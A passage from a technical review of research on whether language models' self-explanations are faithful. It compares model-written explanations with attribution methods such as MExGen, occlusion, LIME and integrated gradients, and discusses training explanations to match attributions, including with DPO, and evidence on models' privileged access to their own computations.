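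The model writes the alternatives because whether an explanation is sufficient depends on the inputs considered, as Nguyen and colleagues prove. Suppose a model labels every review containing "dull" as negative unless the phrase is "never dull". Then "it contains the word dull" fully explains the label among reviews that never use that phrase, but isn't enough among reviews that often do. The result also applies to word lists, so any claim that the words a model names are sufficient needs a stated range of texts.

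Explanations generally failed this test, even though the model had chosen the inputs. Their scores were only weakly related to model size or accuracy, which suggests that larger models alone won't fix the problem. These failures are compatible with the more positive result from February, since an explanation can improve someone's predictions without being enough to determine the answer.

The remaining study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), comes closest to comparing the two kinds of explanation. Hong and Roth turned attributions into sentences, such as one stating which words were most important for the prediction, and compared them with explanations that the models wrote themselves. They used Llama 3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one encyclopedia passage. GPT-5-mini predicted a model's answer to the second question,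 with or without an explanation of the model's answer to the first. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Highest-scoring word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

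The attributions came from MExGen, a method that alters the input and observes the output, so the study doesn't cover gradients or attention. In its tests, whether the explanation was a sentence or a word mattered more than whether a model or a computation had produced it. A sentence selected by MExGen helped much more than the model's own after-the-fact explanation, but a word selected by MExGen didn't help at all.

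Much of the benefit of reasoning written in advance extended to predictions about models that had not written it. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much. It presumably helped with the other models because it clarified what the passage contained.

Single words did poorly partly because of the task. The word that decided one question will often be irrelevant to the next, even in the same passage. Hong and Roth also didn't ask the models to name words, so the table has no row for extractive self-explanations. A researcher could easily add one by putting the words a model names into the template used for the highest-scoring words, with follow-up texts that change a few words of the original instead of asking a new question. This would test both lists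 in the same format and show whether either better predicts the model's behaviour on the texts where they disagree.

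## Training models to give explanations that match attributions

Researchers can also use attributions as training targets, so that the two explanations can agree even when the words they mark don't determine the correct label. If the attribution for the frozen chicken title gives "chicken" the highest score, the target explanation is "chicken", although a person would name "salmonella". With enough such examples, a model could learn to name the words that influence its labels, even when a reader would not guess why they do.

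After a model has been trained to give explanations that agree with an attribution method, a high correlation between the two shows only that the training worked. Whether the explanations are faithful depends on the attribution method and on what the model learned from it.

### One-word explanations built by redaction

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka trained Tulu-2 7B and 13B, two instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, to explain their answers by naming single words. The models judged the sentiment of tweets, the relation between two sentences, and the topic of news headlines.

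The training targets came from a form of occlusion, not from gradients or attention. For each text, the researchers replaced one word at a time with a redaction marker and recorded how far the probability of the model's own label fell. The word whose replacement caused the largest fall became the target. They trained each model on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 of its original instruction examples to preserve its performance on other tasks.

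The table gives the share of named words whose redaction changed the model's label in a fresh chat. The middle column covers models trained on correct labels instead of explanations.

| Model | Texts | Before training | Trained on labels | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 7B | Tweets | 12.0% | 12.6% | 30.0% |
| | Sentence pairs | 19.9% | 16.1% | 45.7% |
| | Headlines | 24.8% | 12.7% | 19.9% |
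| Tulu-2 13B | Tweets | 14.0% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| | Sentence pairs | 17.7% | 18.2% | 29.9% |
| | Headlines | 18.5% | 9.9% | 28.1% |

The trained model's 30.0% for tweets is close to the most that any method of choosing one word could achieve. On a sample of 1,000 tweets, redacting the target word, the one whose redaction lowers the label's probability most, changed only 34.2% of the 7B model's labels. With two possible labels, if redacting any single word would change the label, redacting the target word will change it too.

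The results on the other texts are less certain, because the training may have made some labels easier to change. After training on word explanations, accuracy on headlines fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the 7B model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the 13B model. Falls of more than 20 points are hard to dismiss, although Doi and colleagues see no significant drop. A model that is less sure of its labels may change them more often whichever word is missing, and redacting random words would show how much this affects the results. Accuracy on tweets rose for both models, so this concern is weaker there.

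The gains carried over to longer lists. With no limit on how many words the models could name, training raised the flip rate on tweets from 21.6% to 45.1% for the 7B model and from 23.4% to 43.5% for the 13B model. Naming more words would raise the flip rate by itself, but the trained models also did better when the lists were of equal length, from one word to five.

About half of the gain carried over to new tasks. When trained only on tweets, the 13B model gained 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on headlines, compared with 12.2 and 9.6 when trained directly on those tasks.

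The researchers also tested two other styles of explanation, in which the model redacts the important word or edits the text to reverse its label. Across the three styles and three tasks, training raised faithfulness in 15 of 18 cases. Training on explanations that name the important words in tweets also made the other two styles more faithful on tweets. This is useful evidence because editing a text tests more than the habit of picking a word to redact. However, training on redactions or edits did little to improve faithfulness on unseen tasks.

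### Matching the evidence behind an answer and its explanation

Admoni and colleagues trained free-text explanations, using a different measure of agreement. They treat both the answer and the explanation as outputs $y$ of the same question $x$, and compute the log-probability of each whole text:

$$\mathrm{SLP}(x, y) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An attribution method then scores how much each token in the question contributed to this quantity, once for the answer and once for the explanation. The researchers measure agreement as the correlation between the two sets of scores, which they call self-consistency.

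Self-consistency measures whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same input, so a high score doesn't mean that the explanation names the right words. In one of the paper's questions, which involves sails, the model chooses "windy". An explanation could mention "sails" while its wording depended mostly on another word in the question, or it could depend heavily on "sails" without mentioning it. In the first case, a reader who assumed the answer depended on "sails" might be right even though self-consistency was low. The measure therefore doesn't test extractive self-explanations.

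The Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, a benchmark, contains more than 85,000 answers by Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.2-3B to multiple-choice questions, with about 428,000 explanations. The attributions come from LIME and integrated gradients. For Llama 3.1-8B on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the average Spearman correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients.

Self-consistency was almost the same for right and wrong answers (0.186 and 0.182 with LIME). If both texts agreed only because they reflected the words that determine the correct answer, we would expect less agreement when the model was wrong. But the prompt for the explanation includes the model's answer, so both texts could be reflecting the words that suggest that answer.

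Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman's rank correlation to cosine similarity because it separates explanations of the same answer more clearly. Among five explanations per question, the worst averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32 on Spearman, compared with 0.077 and 0.087 on cosine. In an example about sails, the explanation with the higher Spearman score is correct that wind fills sails, while the lower-scoring one is mostly about calm seas.

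But noise also spreads scores out, so a wide spread doesn't prove that a measure is reliable. If five explanations ranked a prompt's tokens at random, their best and worst Spearman scores would differ by about 0.27 for a prompt of 77 tokens, a plausible length for a question with its instructions and options. LIME's random sampling can't be the whole cause of the wider spread on Spearman, since integrated gradients involves no sampling and also gave a wider spread on Spearman (0.34 to 0.49) than on cosine (0.014 to 0.020).

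A stricter test compares which explanations the two attribution methods prefer. On 10,880 ECQA questions, LIME and integrated gradients shared their top choice about 20% of the time, and their top three choices overlapped by about 60%. Chance alone would give 20% and 60%, although Admoni and colleagues call this result moderate agreement. The explanation that LIME ranks best is apparently no more likely than the others to rank best on integrated gradients.

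### How Direct Preference Optimization works

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. Admoni and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. The model answers a question, and LIME computes the attribution for that answer.
2. The model writes five explanations of the answer, with some randomness so that they differ. LIME computes an attribution for each.
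3. The explanation whose map has the highest Spearman correlation with the answer's map becomes the "chosen" one, $y_c$. The one with the lowest becomes the "rejected" one, $y_r$.
4. Training adjusts the model $\pi$ to favour $y_c$ over $y_r$ more than a frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_0$, does.

The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

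Here $x$ stands for the whole prompt, including the chosen answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen explanation relative to the rejected one, and the constant $\beta$ sets how quickly. With $\beta$ at 5.13, the value for Llama 3.1-8B on ECQA, a difference of only 0.5 in the bracket brings the loss down to 0.07, which leaves little pressure to move further from the original model.

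The gains were small in absolute terms. For Llama 3.1-8B on ECQA, the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206 with LIME, and from 0.425 to 0.437 when the researchers trained and tested with integrated gradients. The correlation for the weakest of the five explanations rose more, from 0.050 to 0.079 with LIME. Accuracy changed by about one point or less.

Llama 3.2-3B's correlation rose from 0.225 to 0.247 when the trained model also answered the questions, but only to 0.227 when it explained the original model's answers. Training on explanations had evidently also changed what the answers were based on. On Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation for the weakest explanations barely changed (0.108 to 0.109) and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232, so there is little sign of a benefit outside the Llama family.

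Supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen explanations for ECQA lowered Llama 3.1-8B's average correlation from 0.182 to 0.107. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model needs the contrast with the rejected text. This makes sense, because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of everything in the chosen explanation, including phrasing it shares with the rejected one, and the data don't show which part made it better. But that explains a lack of improvement more easily than a decline. Perhaps the model learned stock phrasing that depends less on the question, but the comparison covers only one model, one dataset and one attribution method, LIME.

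Improvements on one attribution method also did not carry over to the other. After the two Llama models were trained with integrated gradients on ECQA, their average correlations measured with LIME stayed at 0.177 for one and went from 0.194 to 0.192 for the other. Admoni and colleagues argue that the models weren't exploiting quirks of an attribution method, because cosine similarity improved even though the training used only Spearman correlation. This defence is weak because both measures use the same attribution maps, so a quirk in the maps could raise both.

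### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Researchers use the term *privileged access* for a model's advantage over other models in explaining itself, but they define it in two ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines it as access to internal variables that outside study of behaviour can't reliably recover. Li and colleagues use a comparison, which is easier to test: models trained to explain their own computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain those computations.

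In their test on inputs, Li and colleagues added a hint, such as "The answer is B", to multiple-choice exam questions. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B to predict whether an answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. Each model learned to explain both itself and the other, while the version being explained stayed fixed during training. The table gives the share of predictions that were right on both counts.

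| Model being explained | Qwen explains | Llama explains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 56.7% | 63.8% |

Each model was best explained by itself, and training was essential, since the untrained models scored below 9% on themselves. But a model can predict what it would have answered without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question again. A copy of Qwen will tend to give Qwen's answer, right or wrong, while Llama will tend to give its own. This advantage is real, but it comes from being able to repeat the task and doesn't necessarily require knowing how the hint affected the first answer. For Llama, the advantage was much smaller when the score covered only whether the answer would change (an F1 of 74.2, against 71.3 for Qwen).

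In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage. They based their questions on surprising behaviour in realistic conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a short function called with the values 10 and 2. It made the error in 26 of 30 replies, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

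They used such experiments to build yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The answer is "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B on the same questions about each model. Both models improved, but neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversations.

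Karvonen and colleagues don't know why their result differs from the earlier one with the same two model families. Part of the reason may be that a model can work out the one-letter answer to an exam question again while it writes its explanation, but it can't sample 30 long replies to an edited prompt before saying yes or no. It has to judge from what it knows about such edits, and another capable model may know just as much. Three tools that translate a model's activations into descriptions gave an outside predictor no advantage over reading the conversation.

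Models not trained to explain themselves also give mixed evidence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, some models had an advantage in explaining themselves that could come from the reasoning they wrote before answering, but the Gemma 3 models had an advantage without writing any. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predict other models'.

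### What a trained model may have learned instead

A model trained to match an attribution method also learns the method's errors. For about two thirds of the tweets in Doi and colleagues' sample, redacting the target word left the 7B model's label unchanged, but the training still presented it as the most important word. Some of these tweets probably contained two words that provided the same evidence, and occlusion can't reliably rank such words. The masking test won't reliably detect these errors because it uses the same redaction marker as the method that produced the targets.

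The model may also have learned which words usually score highly, without using information about its own computation. After training on tweets, the 13B model's faithful explanations most often listed words such as "not", "no", "hate" and "love". On headlines, they listed "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks". Doi and colleagues take this change as a sign that the model doesn't rely on a fixed rule. The change does rule out a memorised list of sentiment words, but a model could make the same switch just by knowing what news topics are.

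Researchers could build a simple baseline by averaging each word's attribution score over the training texts, then choosing the word in a new text with the highest average. They could then test the trained model on texts where this baseline and the actual attribution disagree. If the model's explanations match the attribution on those texts, and do so more often than those of a second model with the same training, the model has learned more than each word's typical score.

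An even better test would change the model after collecting the targets. *Introspective Coupling* (June 2026) is a precedent. It trained Qwen3-8B to predict how removing a cue would affect the model's answers, using the model's original behaviour as the target. Training changed some of that behaviour, which made the old targets wrong. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

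This happened only when the training included a penalty for drifting far from the original behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old targets better. The researchers also copied activations from one prompt to another and found that the changes in answers and explanations correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the one trained without it. These results suggest that the model used some of the same processing to produce its answers and explanations. However, the question points out the cue in these tests, and naming the decisive word unprompted is harder.

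For word explanations, researchers could first train a model to give explanations that match its attributions, then fine-tune it on labels alone so that an actor's name affects how it classifies film reviews. The name should change the label in some reviews but not in others, such as those that are clearly positive or negative without it. Replacing the name with a neutral one would show which reviews it affects, without relying on the attribution method. A model that has only learned that the name usually matters would mention it in both kinds of review, while one that draws on the computation behind each answer should mention it mainly where the replacement changes the label.
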